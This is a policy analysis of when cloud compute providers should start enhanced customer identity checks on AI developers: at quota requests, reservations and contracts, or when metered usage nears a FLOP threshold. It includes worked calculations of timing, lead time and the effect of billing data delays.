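# When to Trigger Enhanced Checks on Cloud Customers: Before a Training Run or After Compute Is Used

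## Customer checks, compute tiers and how a training run uses compute

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for days or months. Few can afford to build a data centre, so most rent computing hardware, usually as a cloud service, from compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Several proposals would require these providers to identify their largest customers, roughly as banks must, so that a government can learn who is training the most powerful models and have some of those customers cut off. The check could start when a customer places an order, before any training, or when the customer's metered compute use reaches a set total, by which time the training run is already under way.

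### Ordinary and enhanced checks

Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed early version of the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They use "compute provider" for any entity that gives access to computing power, but leave open whether the term should cover companies that train on their own machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) do cover these companies, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by classing its usage as internal. This matters because several leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with firms that do. A rule based on customers' orders misses in-house training runs, because they involve no outside customer and no order.

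Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), means establishing who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The practice comes from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people behind them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. For customers they rate as higher risk, banks must apply closer scrutiny, known as enhanced due diligence. Proposals about AI chips include the same two levels of scrutiny, and the enhanced check is the closer one.

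Enhanced checks differ from ordinary ones mostly in how far the checker looks past the customer's own paperwork. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that chip exporters ordinarily collect a customer's business name and address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some exporters also compare these with a local business registry. In the proposed enhanced check, the exporter would trace ownership up through parent companies, with shareholding percentages, and record the directors, the intended use and the site of the machines. It would then screen all of these names against five US government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties. This takes a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest automated screening platforms, though they concede that a platform with outdated or incomplete data will miss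 a well-hidden owner.

Egan and Heim's version for cloud customers is similar but adds some checks that suit rented hardware. The provider would ask what the compute is for and whether the customer is subletting it. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it.

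### Why some proposals use volume

A bank applies closer checks to customers who look risky. Avellar and Grunewald take the same approach to chip exports, using red flags to trigger their enhanced check, such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business. Egan and Heim would instead trigger the check when a customer's compute volume, measured in FLOP, reaches a tier, meaning a range of volume that brings stricter treatment. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic on a chip, and a training run's size is the total number it performs.

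The case for volume rests on the finding that as training compute increases, models' prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly and their capabilities tend to grow, though much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that developers can estimate a run's compute before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Providers already have the necessary records because they bill by the chip-hour (one AI chip rented for one hour), and they can convert chip-hours into FLOP without reading a customer's code or data. A high tier would also leave nearly all customers unaffected. When Egan and Heim wrote, a tier at the level of GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of models.

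Compute volume is a crude proxy for risk, though. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, points to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates in the law journal article equate this gain to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Some dangerous work never needed much compute, and Avellar and Grunewald make this point about weapons of mass destruction. These objections seem to me to apply more to rules that treat a large run as proof of danger than to rules that use size to decide which customers' ownership documents to review.

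The law journal article itself recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that verifying cloud customers is incompatible with privacy rules. Egan and Heim answer that metering needs no access to customer data. This is true, but it doesn't address the enhanced check, which collects home addresses and identity numbers.

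Customers can also stay below a tier's threshold by splitting their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that they will spread compute across providers or jurisdictions, just as some depositors broke their money into smaller sums when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. The consequences of exceeding the threshold vary by proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to refuse unverified customers compute above the threshold.

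The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The Act's duties apply to the company that provides the model, and the European Commission can change this threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for reporting by developers. It also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which a rule proposed in 2024 would have implemented. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and his administration put agencies' rules and other actions based on it under review. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

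### From chips to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald give the formula by which a provider would calculate a customer's compute:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The provider knows the number of chips from the order and their peak speed from the manufacturer. The share of peak, or utilisation, is always below 100% in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Nobody knows the running time for certain until the run stops.

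Peak speeds also depend on whether the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's product page for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a common number format for training. According to an NVIDIA data sheet, that figure assumes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high, or about 989 trillion. For the newer GB200, NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion FLOP per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 5,000 trillion per chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the speed without sparsity at 2,500 trillion per chip.

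The table applies these speeds to two hypothetical customers and an illustrative tier of 10^25 FLOP. Customer A rents 8,000 H100s. Customer B rents 100,000 GB200-generation chips, each doing an effective 10^15 FLOP per second. Both cases assume 40% utilisation, and all values below the third row are calculated.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak per chip, FLOP per second | 989 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
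| Share of peak achieved | 40% | 40% |
| FLOP per day | 2.7 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | about 37 days | about 28 hours |
| Chip-hours used by then | about 7 million | about 2.8 million |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | about a year | under 12 days |

Customer A's cluster does 8,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes a little under 37 days. Customer B's cluster does 10^20 FLOP per second and reaches 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds.

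These results depend on the assumptions. Customer A would take 49 days at 30% utilisation and 29 days at 50%. Someone who missed the asterisk on the H100's specifications would predict 18 days. The number format also matters, because the H100's listed peak in FP8, a less precise format, is twice its BF16 peak, so the same billed hour can hold up to twice as many operations. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it apply a default figure to the billed hours or estimate from power draw. A metered total in FLOP is therefore an estimate, and a provider that knows neither the format nor the utilisation could be off by a factor of two or more.

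Writing the tier in chip-hours would avoid the conversion, but the amount of computation needed to reach the tier would then change with each generation of hardware. If a regulator set the tier at customer A's 7 million chip-hours, customer B could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching it.

A legal threshold such as the EU's counts the compute used for a single model, including fine-tuning it and generating synthetic data for it. A cloud provider measures all the compute a customer uses, including failed runs, small experiments and serving finished models to users. A customer can therefore pass 10^25 FLOP in billed work without training any single model with that much compute. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other work using technical data they already have, but that they could not tell what the model was trained on without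 access to code and data.

### The timing problem

Before the run, the provider knows what the customer has ordered but has to guess what the customer will use. A quota is the most capacity an account may run at once, so it limits the rate of computation but not the total. A customer with a quota of 8,000 H100s could carry out customer A's run or leave them all idle. A reservation sets capacity aside for a stated period, which also puts a ceiling on the total. Over 60 days, 8,000 H100s could perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full peak and 1.6 × 10^25 at 40%. The provider can't tell from either arrangement whether the customer means to train one large model or serve a chatbot, though the developer usually knows. According to the AI Act, training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so developers can tell beforehand whether they will pass the threshold.

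Once a training run is under way, the provider can measure how much compute the customer has used but cannot take it back. The customer already has a partly trained model, and if it has copied out a checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume, it may be able to continue elsewhere. Egan and Heim stress that a provider can shut off cloud access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. This is a real advantage of cloud access, but shutting it off only affects compute the customer has not yet used.

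These weaknesses affect both possible starting events. A commitment trigger starts the check when a customer requests, reserves or contracts for capacity. A usage trigger starts it when metered consumption reaches a set amount. Egan and Heim want elements of both, because contracts often specify the total compute at the outset but some customers buy more over time. They would have providers monitor use continuously and bring customers into the process before they cross the threshold.

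A provider can finish an enhanced check before the customer crosses the tier only if the lead time is longer than the verification time. Lead time is the interval between the trigger firing and the customer crossing the tier, and verification time is how long the provider needs to complete the check. Suppose both invented customers sign their contracts 30 days before training starts. A commitment trigger then gives customer A's provider a lead time of about 67 days and customer B's about 31. A usage trigger set at the tier itself gives neither provider any lead time. With a warning level at half the tier, customer A's provider would have about 18 days and customer B's about 14 hours, so a week-long check would finish well before customer A crossed the tier but several days after customer B did. The commitment trigger gives more time but relies on weaker information, so it will also fire on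 capacity that customers never use and on large orders unrelated to training.

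## Triggers based on quota requests, reservations and contracts

Quota requests, reservations and contracts can all trigger a check, but they differ in how firmly they bind the customer. A quota request does not commit the customer to anything. A reservation commits it to paying for chips for a fixed period, and a large contract can run for years and cover clusters that the provider has not yet built. The provider generally learns more from firmer commitments, but customers may make them much further ahead of training.

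### Quota requests

A customer that wants to run more chips at once than its account allows asks the provider to raise its quota, and the provider approves or refuses. From the request, the provider learns the type of hardware and the requested limit, but not when the customer will use the chips, for how long, or whether it will use them.

The provider has to assume a duration to apply a tier defined in FLOP. The table shows how many H100s, each performing 989 trillion FLOP per second, an account would have to run continuously to reach 10^25 FLOP.

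| Assumed period of use | H100s needed at full peak speed | H100s needed at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 3,900 | about 9,750 |
| 90 days | about 1,300 | about 3,250 |
| One year | about 320 | about 800 |

Under the same tier, a rule that assumed a year of use at peak performance would start a check on anyone who asked for 320 H100s, while a rule that assumed 30 days at 40% of peak would let a request for 9,000 pass.

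Another problem is that once the provider has raised a quota, the customer can start work that afternoon or two years later without making a new request. Google Cloud lets customers create on-demand machines immediately, without scheduling or approval, as long as it has chips available. If the provider ran no check when it raised the quota, its only lead time is the time the customer takes to reach the tier after starting work.

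The biggest drawback of relying on quota requests is that large training orders often bypass them. Google Cloud does not count self-service reservations against a customer's GPU quota. For larger blocks, which customers arrange through an account team, it raises the quota itself before delivery. Amazon Web Services (AWS) likewise does not count reserved machines toward a customer's on-demand limits. A check triggered only by quota requests would therefore miss orders for the products that both companies designed for large training jobs.

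Quotas still cover what customers rent without a reservation. At Google Cloud, this includes on-demand machines and two cheaper options. Flex-start machines run for up to seven days once capacity is available. Spot machines cost up to 91% less, but Google can take them back at any time. Google Cloud recommends Spot for distributed training that tolerates faults, so a patient developer who saves checkpoints often could do some training this way. A quota limits such unreserved use fairly well, and a provider could decline to raise it past a set level until it has checked the customer.

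### Reservations

Both providers sell reservations that a customer can make without speaking to anyone. AWS calls its version Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the customer specifies the type and number of instances (rented servers, which hold eight chips each in the main H100 version), the duration, the earliest start and the latest end. AWS then offers a start time, a location and a price. Supply and demand set the price, which stays fixed after purchase. The same chip-hours can cost different amounts in different weeks, so the price is a poor guide to FLOP.

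According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one Capacity Block can contain up to 64 instances, and an organisation's accounts can together reserve up to 256 instances for any given date. Customers can book a block from eight weeks to 30 minutes before it starts, and they can't cancel it.

Google Cloud's equivalent is a reservation in "calendar mode". According to *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, the customer specifies the type and number of machines, the data-centre zone, the start and end times, and whether other projects in its organisation will share the capacity. Each request can cover up to 80 GPU machines for up to 90 days. The customer must submit it at least 87 hours before the start, or six hours for TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

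Google Cloud reviews these requests within a minute. The only cause of failure it describes is a shortage of machines in the chosen zone, so the review appears to check availability, not the customer. Google Cloud may screen customers before this point. Its *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode* says that some customers may not be eligible for the feature and directs them to an account or sales team, but doesn't give the criteria.

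Customers arrange larger or longer orders with the provider's staff. In Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer gives the team the same basic details, along with its preferences for maintenance and for sharing the machines. Google prepares a draft, the customer submits it, and Google approves it within a few minutes. Because the customer and the account team have already settled the order in conversation, an enhanced check that began with the formal submission would come after the real decision, possibly just before the machines became available.

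| | AWS Capacity Blocks | Google Cloud calendar mode | Google Cloud account team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest order | 64 instances per block; 256 per organisation on any date | 80 GPU machines per request | Varies with machine type and availability |
| Longest period | 182 days | 90 days | Can exceed three years |
| Shortest notice | 30 minutes | 87 hours for GPUs | Submission before the start time |
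| Formal approval | Purchase of an available offer | Within a minute | Within a few minutes of submission |
| Cancellation | None | More than 30 days before the start, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away | None once provisioning begins |

Unlike a quota, a reservation caps total FLOP. It is also a more serious commitment, because the customer pays for the whole period even if the machines sit idle, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*. None of the forms includes a question about what the chips are for, so a provider that wanted to know would have to add one.

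When Google approves a request, it creates an empty reservation and adds the machines at the start time. In between, Google can check the customer without interrupting any training. If a customer buys an AWS block that starts in 30 minutes, there is almost no time for this, so AWS would have to delay the start or run the check while the customer was already computing.

### Contracts

Customers negotiate with the provider when they need clusters beyond the self-service limits. Heim and Egan (2023) write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, that in many cases the provider designs and builds the cluster for one customer. They cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with AWS as examples of the relationships that such access often involves, but acknowledge that how the parties arrange these clusters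 is "somewhat opaque" from outside.

In these negotiations the provider learns the type and number of chips, the delivery dates, the price, and usually how the customer wants the chips networked. Its sales staff can also ask the customer directly what the chips are for. Some contracts are more modest, such as the formal commitment Google Cloud attaches to a reservation when a customer books through its account team for a year or longer. Google's discounts are deeper for commitments of three years or more.

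A contract can give a provider far more time than it needs to check a customer, but the information the provider collects at signing goes out of date. Suppose a customer signs in January 2026 for 20,000 H100s, and the provider delivers them in four batches of 5,000 between January and October 2027. At 40% utilisation, the first batch alone would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. A check that began at signing could take a year and still finish by the first delivery. But the ownership records would be 12 months old by then and 21 months old at the last delivery, and the customer might have new investors, new directors or a different plan for the chips.

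The provider can remedy this with fairly little extra work by doing the full check at signing and confirming ownership and purpose shortly before each delivery. At the first delivery, there would be no training run on the new cluster to interrupt. At later deliveries, the provider could withhold the new batch without affecting the chips already running. Egan and Heim list a similar possible requirement, that providers watch for contract changes that bring a customer over the threshold.

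Long contracts also inflate the total. A company that rents 267 H100s for three years contracts for about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but it might be running a chatbot for a few corporate clients. To use that much compute on a single model, it would have to continue the training run for all three years, which no developer would plan to do. Comparing a contract's total with the tier would still put this company in the same class as a developer with 10,000 chips.

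One fix is to count only the compute that the contract provides within a set window, such as six months. The 267 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. Another fix is to require a minimum rate of computation as well as a minimum total. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both figures, though their aim is to catch customers that complete one large training run in stages at several providers. Each provider would then see a high rate but an unremarkable total.

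### Do providers still get advance notice?

Egan and Heim concede that a provider will struggle to identify in advance which customers will cross a threshold. But they argue that in practice large orders reach the provider early, for three reasons. Chips are scarce, so anyone who needs thousands of them must ask in advance. Developers want a single, tightly connected cluster, which they can't assemble from whatever chips happen to be free in different data centres. And orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay.

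This was in October 2023. That December, Heim and Egan wrote that access to more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation with the provider.

AWS launched Capacity Blocks on 1 November 2023, between the publication of the two papers. At launch, AWS (2023) allowed a customer to reserve up to 512 H100s for at most 14 days. At 40% utilisation, the largest block could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of a 10^25 FLOP tier, so self-service reservations did not undermine the argument at the time.

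By February 2025, AWS had extended the maximum duration to six months (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available*, 2025), and in June 2026 it offered US government customers the same term (AWS, 2026). An organisation that reserved its full 256 instances would have 2,048 H100s. Over 182 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, crossing the tier after about 143 days. At the $5 per GPU-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the full reservation would cost about $45 million. That is well within the range where they expected a sales team to be involved, but AWS describes buying blocks through a web console or the command line.

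Faster chips widen the gap. If each instance held eight chips that could do 2,500 trillion FLOP per second, the same 256 instances would cross the tier in about 57 days.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. AWS's documentation sets out what a customer may reserve, but it doesn't show that four full-sized blocks are ever available at the same time for six months. The need for a connected cluster is also still a constraint. AWS places the instances within a block close together but doesn't promise to place separate blocks near each other, so a developer might find the links between blocks too slow for a single training run.

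More importantly, even if the customer booked a cluster of this size only half an hour before the start, the customer would need 143 days with H100s to cross the tier. It is less safe than in 2023 to assume that a salesperson will see the order, but the provider still has time for an enhanced check if its systems add up the blocks and flag the total when the customer buys them.

The argument is also much stronger for a higher tier. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, more than 23 times the limit for Capacity Blocks. Even with the faster chips, a single organisation could perform only about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months of AWS self-service. A customer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP on that timescale would almost certainly have to negotiate, though one planning 10^25 FLOP might not.

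Scarcity is the least reliable of the three reasons because it depends on the market. The providers' own descriptions suggest that GPUs are still scarce. In 2025 AWS called its GPU instances "highly sought-after", and Google Cloud supplies on-demand GPUs on a best-effort basis and suggests other options to customers who want a better chance of getting them. But these are sales materials and don't show how long customers wait. Customers who can get chips the same day don't need to book eight weeks ahead, and those who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason not to.

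A regulator that wanted reliable notice would have to require it, for example by setting a minimum lead time for orders above a certain size. Google's 87-hour notice period shows that a provider can run a large reservation business with such a requirement, but 87 hours may be too short for an enhanced check that has to trace owners through several countries.

### A worked example: 8,000 H100s for 30 days

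Even when the provider knows the chips and the dates, it has to decide how much computation to expect from them. Consider a customer that reserves 8,000 H100s for 30 days, under a rule that requires an enhanced check at 10^25 FLOP. At full peak speed the cluster would perform

8,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is twice the tier. At 40% utilisation the result is about 0.82 × 10^25, which keeps the customer below the tier. The table adds other assumptions a provider might make.

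| Assumption | Total over 30 days | Reaches 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak with sparsity, full use | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| BF16 peak without sparsity, full use | 2.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| BF16, 50% utilisation | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| BF16, 40% utilisation | 0.82 × 10^25 | No |
| BF16, 30% utilisation | 0.62 × 10^25 | No |
| FP8 without sparsity, 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The break-even utilisation is just under 49% in BF16. When the customer places the order, the provider knows neither the utilisation nor the number format, and the customer may not know the utilisation precisely either. Whether this customer is checked therefore depends on what the rule's writer chose to assume.

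Published estimates vary in the same way. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. At 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that used the larger number as its trigger would miss a customer with 50,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues treat the compute available to a customer as a budget, which sets an upper limit on what any one job can use. This favours assuming full peak speed when deciding whom to check. In practice, the assumption lowers the tier, so a customer that achieves 40% of peak would face a check once its reservation could be expected to deliver 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The BF16 peak is also not a true upper limit, since a customer could exceed it by training in FP8 at more than 50% utilisation.

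The number of extra customers caught by assuming full peak depends on how many have orders a little below the tier. Egan and Heim expect very few, because they think most customers will either use far less compute than the threshold or go well past it from the outset. They made this prediction before anyone could reserve 2,048 chips for six months from a web console. If they are wrong, some mid-sized companies will have to hand over ownership documents unnecessarily, which seems a smaller error than missing a customer that trains efficiently. The 40% figure is more useful for estimating how much compute the customer will really have used by the end.

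The result is sensitive to dates as well. At 40% utilisation, a one-week extension would be enough to take this customer across the tier.

### Checks on customers that never cross the tier

Some checks triggered by quota requests, reservations or contracts will be unnecessary, for example when a customer never uses its quota. Providers can avoid most of these by basing the full check on reservations and contracts, and using quotas to limit all other compute use.

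Some customers will also cancel after triggering a check. Google Cloud lets customers cancel a calendar reservation free of charge while the start is more than 30 days away, so a company can reserve chips 60 days ahead, trigger a check and then cancel. The provider could do the quick work at booking, such as collecting documents and screening names, and leave the slower tracing of ownership until the reservation becomes binding, with about 30 days left to finish it. AWS customers can't cancel, so AWS has no reason to delay the ownership work.

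It is harder to tell whether customers will use the chips to train a large model, because the same product can suit several uses. Google Cloud recommends calendar mode for pre-training, fine-tuning, scientific simulation and temporary surges in demand from users.

Heim and Egan suggested looking at the type of cluster. They argued that training needs a large number of chips with fast connections between all of them, while a provider can spread the work of serving users across many smaller groups, even in different data centres. This clue has become weaker. Google Cloud now markets its tightly connected clusters for large-scale inference (running finished models) and reasoning models as well as for training. In calendar mode, it requires every GPU reservation to use the dense layout, whatever its purpose. A request for a dense cluster is therefore weak evidence of purpose at the sizes available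 through self-service, though it is probably still a good clue when the request is for tens of thousands of connected chips.

Heim and colleagues propose that each provider list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. Customers seeking one of these would undergo an identity check and declare their intended use. The provider would later compare the declaration with technical data from the cluster and follow up on any mismatch. This is in effect a commitment trigger based on the type of cluster, so it doesn't require a prediction of total FLOP. Its weakness is that the provider can't check the declaration against actual use until the work begins.

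A truthful declaration can remove another source of error. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute in total as the actual training run. By that estimate, a customer who orders exactly 10^25 FLOP might train a model on 2.5 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference hardly affects an ownership check, since the customer controls the same chips either way, but it matters a good deal if the order also serves as evidence that the customer is about to cross a legal threshold for a single model.

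When customers do declare a very large training run, the provider can ask for more evidence before granting access to the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could demand proof that the developer has notified the government, where the law requires notification. Egan and Heim suggest that a request for much more compute than today's leading models needed could itself be a sign of high risk, and that the provider might have to report it.

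### Compute that a check at signing misses

The opposite error is to miss a customer who crosses the tier through several orders that are each below it. For example, AWS's limits allow a block of 512 H100s for 182 days. This comes to about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP if the provider assumes full use at the BF16 peak without sparsity, which is below a 10^25 tier. Four such blocks come to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.3 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. A provider that tested each order separately would not start a check under either assumption.

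The provider has to add up the customer's orders across all of its accounts. AWS already does much of this to enforce its limit of 256 instances, which applies to an organisation's accounts combined. Google's limit of 80 machines applies to each request, so Google would need to add requests together, including those from different projects in the same organisation. Adding up orders doesn't help if the customer presents itself as several unrelated companies. Tracing owners is partly meant to detect this, but the provider won't have done it for customers that appear small.

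Renewals create the same gap over time. The customer in the worked example could reserve 30 days without triggering a check and then add a week. A renewal is hard for the provider to miss, because the machines stop without one. AWS, for example, begins shutting down instances 30 minutes before a block ends. If the provider recalculates the total whenever a customer asks for an extension or more chips, it can start the check then. However, the notice may be short, and the customer will by then be anxious to continue its training run.

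On-demand use is harder to cover because it may not involve a new order. A customer could reserve few enough chips to stay below the tier and get the rest as on-demand or Spot machines, under a quota it obtained long before. The provider can lower the quotas of customers it hasn't checked, or count unused quota as if the customer had ordered it. If it counts unused quota, it would again have to assume a duration, and it would penalise companies that keep spare quota for emergencies. Otherwise the provider has to rely on its meters, which record this use as it happens.

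A provider can't see the orders its customers place with competitors. Heim and Egan would require providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for comparing lists, so that a provider would learn only whether one of its near-threshold customers was also a heavy user elsewhere. They also propose that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region have contracted for. Regional totals wouldn't identify a customer that was splitting its orders, but a sudden rise in orders below the threshold could suggest where to look.

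## Triggers based on metered usage

A usage trigger can catch customers whose orders never attracted attention, because the provider meters everyone's use to bill for it. Whether the check finishes before the customer crosses the tier depends on how fast the customer is computing, how old the provider's usage figures are and how long the check takes.

### From chip-hours to an alert

For every hour that customer A's 8,000 H100s run, the provider records 8,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a chip-hour is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so the provider adds about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP to the customer's running total. It then compares the total with the tier, again 10^25 FLOP in this example, and sends an alert if the total has passed a warning level. A warning set at 80% of the tier would go out after about 5.6 million chip-hours. Customer B's total grows much faster, by 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP an hour, or 3.6%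 of the tier.

The conversion is quick, but a wrong assumption in it can make the alert early or late. Suppose the provider assumes 40% utilisation and customer A achieves 50%. When the meter shows 80% of the tier, the customer has already reached 100%. Providers can avoid such late alerts by counting the maximum FLOP available to the customer, which Heim and Egan say providers can easily calculate from billing records. But for a customer at 40% utilisation, the meter would then show 2.5 times the compute actually used, and the 80% warning would go out at 32% of the tier.

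The provider also has to decide when the count begins. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes spending budgets that reset every month by default and open-ended ones that track all spending since a chosen date. A monthly reset would work badly here because a training run can span two months. If customer A started training on 15 June, it would use 44% of the tier by the end of the month, and the meter would return to zero. When the customer crossed the tier on 21 July, the meter would show only 56%, so the 80% warning would never go out. A total that never resets would flag too many customers, because even a small company serving a chatbot will eventually cross any tier. A rolling window, such as the past six months, avoids both problems.

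### How late the data arrive

The documentation for the budget tools that cloud providers offer customers to control their spending gives some idea of how long chip use takes to appear in the providers' records.

AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. It warns that a customer may pass a budget threshold before the notification arrives, because billing lags behind use. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, cost and usage data for its Azure cloud are typically available within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure compares them with the customer's budget every 24 hours. In a bad case, the two delays could add up to about two days. Prasad described a similar delay in *budget evaluated spend*, a post on Microsoft's question forum. The budget still showed £99.78 a couple of days after spending had passed the £100 trigger. The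 accepted answer, from a user whose name suggests they work for Microsoft, was that budgets usually take 24 to 48 hours to catch up.

Google Cloud's actual cost figures are typically available within a day but sometimes take longer, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. For some services, Google can act sooner by using rough estimates based on list prices, so the delay is partly a design choice. Similarly, Snowflake, a data company that does not specialise in training chips, lets customers refresh their budgets every hour if they pay for the extra computation (*Cost management*, 2025).

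The table shows how much of a 10^25 FLOP tier each hypothetical customer would use during delays of different lengths. The percentages are the author's calculations.

| Delay | Where a delay of this length appears | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Snowflake's hourly refresh | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 8 hours | Lower end of Microsoft's range for cost data | 0.9% | 29% |
| 12 hours | Upper end of the usual gap between AWS updates | 1.4% | 43% |
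| 24 hours | Google Cloud's typical limit for actual costs | 2.7% | 86% |
| 48 hours | Upper figure in the Microsoft forum answer | 5.5% | 173% |

Customer A computes slowly enough that even a two-day delay hardly matters. If the provider's records were a day old, they would show a total of 14% for customer B when it crossed the tier.

Providers can probably see large customers' activity before it appears in their budget tools. Heim and colleagues report that providers already collect data on power consumption and on network traffic between machines to keep their services running properly. A provider could use these data to tell that 100,000 chips were busy without waiting for the bill. For a reserved cluster, it could estimate usage by multiplying the number of chips by the hours since the reservation began. A one-day delay is therefore a reasonable assumption for a trigger added to an existing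 billing system, but a pessimistic one for a system designed for the purpose.

### What an alert does

Most budget alerts only notify the customer. When an Azure customer exceeds its budget, Microsoft sends a notification and the machines keep running. Customers who want the machines to stop automatically have to set that up themselves. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* explains how to write a script that stops optional machines at 80% of the budget and all machines at 100%.

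AWS customers can attach actions to their alerts. In one AWS example, an account that reaches 80% of its budget loses permission to create further resources, which would not affect a training run already in progress. Customers can also have AWS stop machines, but AWS warns that an automatic scaling system managing those machines will restart or replace them unless a second action removes the system's permission to do so.

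Google Cloud offers a firmer control, called a spend cap. Google emails the customer when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and then pauses new use of the service. The cap is available for only four services, including access to Google's Gemini models. It does not cover Compute Engine, which customers use to rent machines. The cap also leaves persistent resources running, so even if Google extended it to rented machines, it might not stop a cluster that was already training.

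The customer controls all of these tools. It chooses the amount, receives the emails and can lift the pause imposed by Google's spend cap. A usage trigger for customer verification would need to alert the provider's compliance staff at a threshold the customer couldn't change. Providers could probably build one without much new technology, since their budget tools already total each account's use and compare it with a limit several times a day.

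### Testing warnings at 50% and 80%

Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, but their paper gives two accounts of what a warning should lead to. In the main text, the provider moves customers into the verification process as they approach the threshold. In the appendix, the warnings only keep the provider aware of the customer, and verification begins when the customer meets the threshold. Customers who have not completed it lose access. Heim and Egan repeated the appendix's version two months later.

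Since that version leaves no lead time, it makes more sense to test the stronger one, in which the warning itself starts the check. Let T be the tier, f the fraction of the tier at which the warning goes out, and r the customer's rate of consumption. The customer still has (1 − f)T to use when it reaches the warning level, so

lead time = (1 − f)T / r.

For customer A, T / r is about 36.6 days, so a warning at 80% leaves 0.2 × 36.6 ≈ 7.3 days. For customer B, T / r is about 27.8 hours, so the same warning leaves about 5.6 hours. The table also shows the lead times for a warning at 50% and the effect of day-old records. These lead times are also the author's calculations.

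| Warning | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, no delay | 18.3 days | 13.9 hours |
| 80%, no delay | 7.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 50%, data one day old | 17.3 days | Arrives 10 hours after the customer crosses |
| 80%, data one day old | 6.3 days | Arrives 18 hours after the customer crosses |

Suppose an enhanced check takes ten days. This figure is an assumption. Egan and Heim expect customers to already have their ownership details ready for their banks, so some checks will be much quicker. Others will be slower. Heim and colleagues note that enhanced checks in finance can involve commissioning intelligence reports on a customer or its owners, and they think similar measures may be necessary when a well-resourced customer is trying to hide its identity.

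If the check takes ten days and the usage data is a day old, the 50% warning comes early enough for customer A, but the 80% warning comes nearly four days too late. For customer B, even the 50% warning comes after the customer has reached the tier. In general, the 50% warning works only for customers that take at least 22 days to reach the tier, and the 80% warning only for those that take at least 55. At 40% utilisation, that limits the 50% warning to clusters of up to about 13,300 H100s and the 80% warning to clusters of up to about 5,300.

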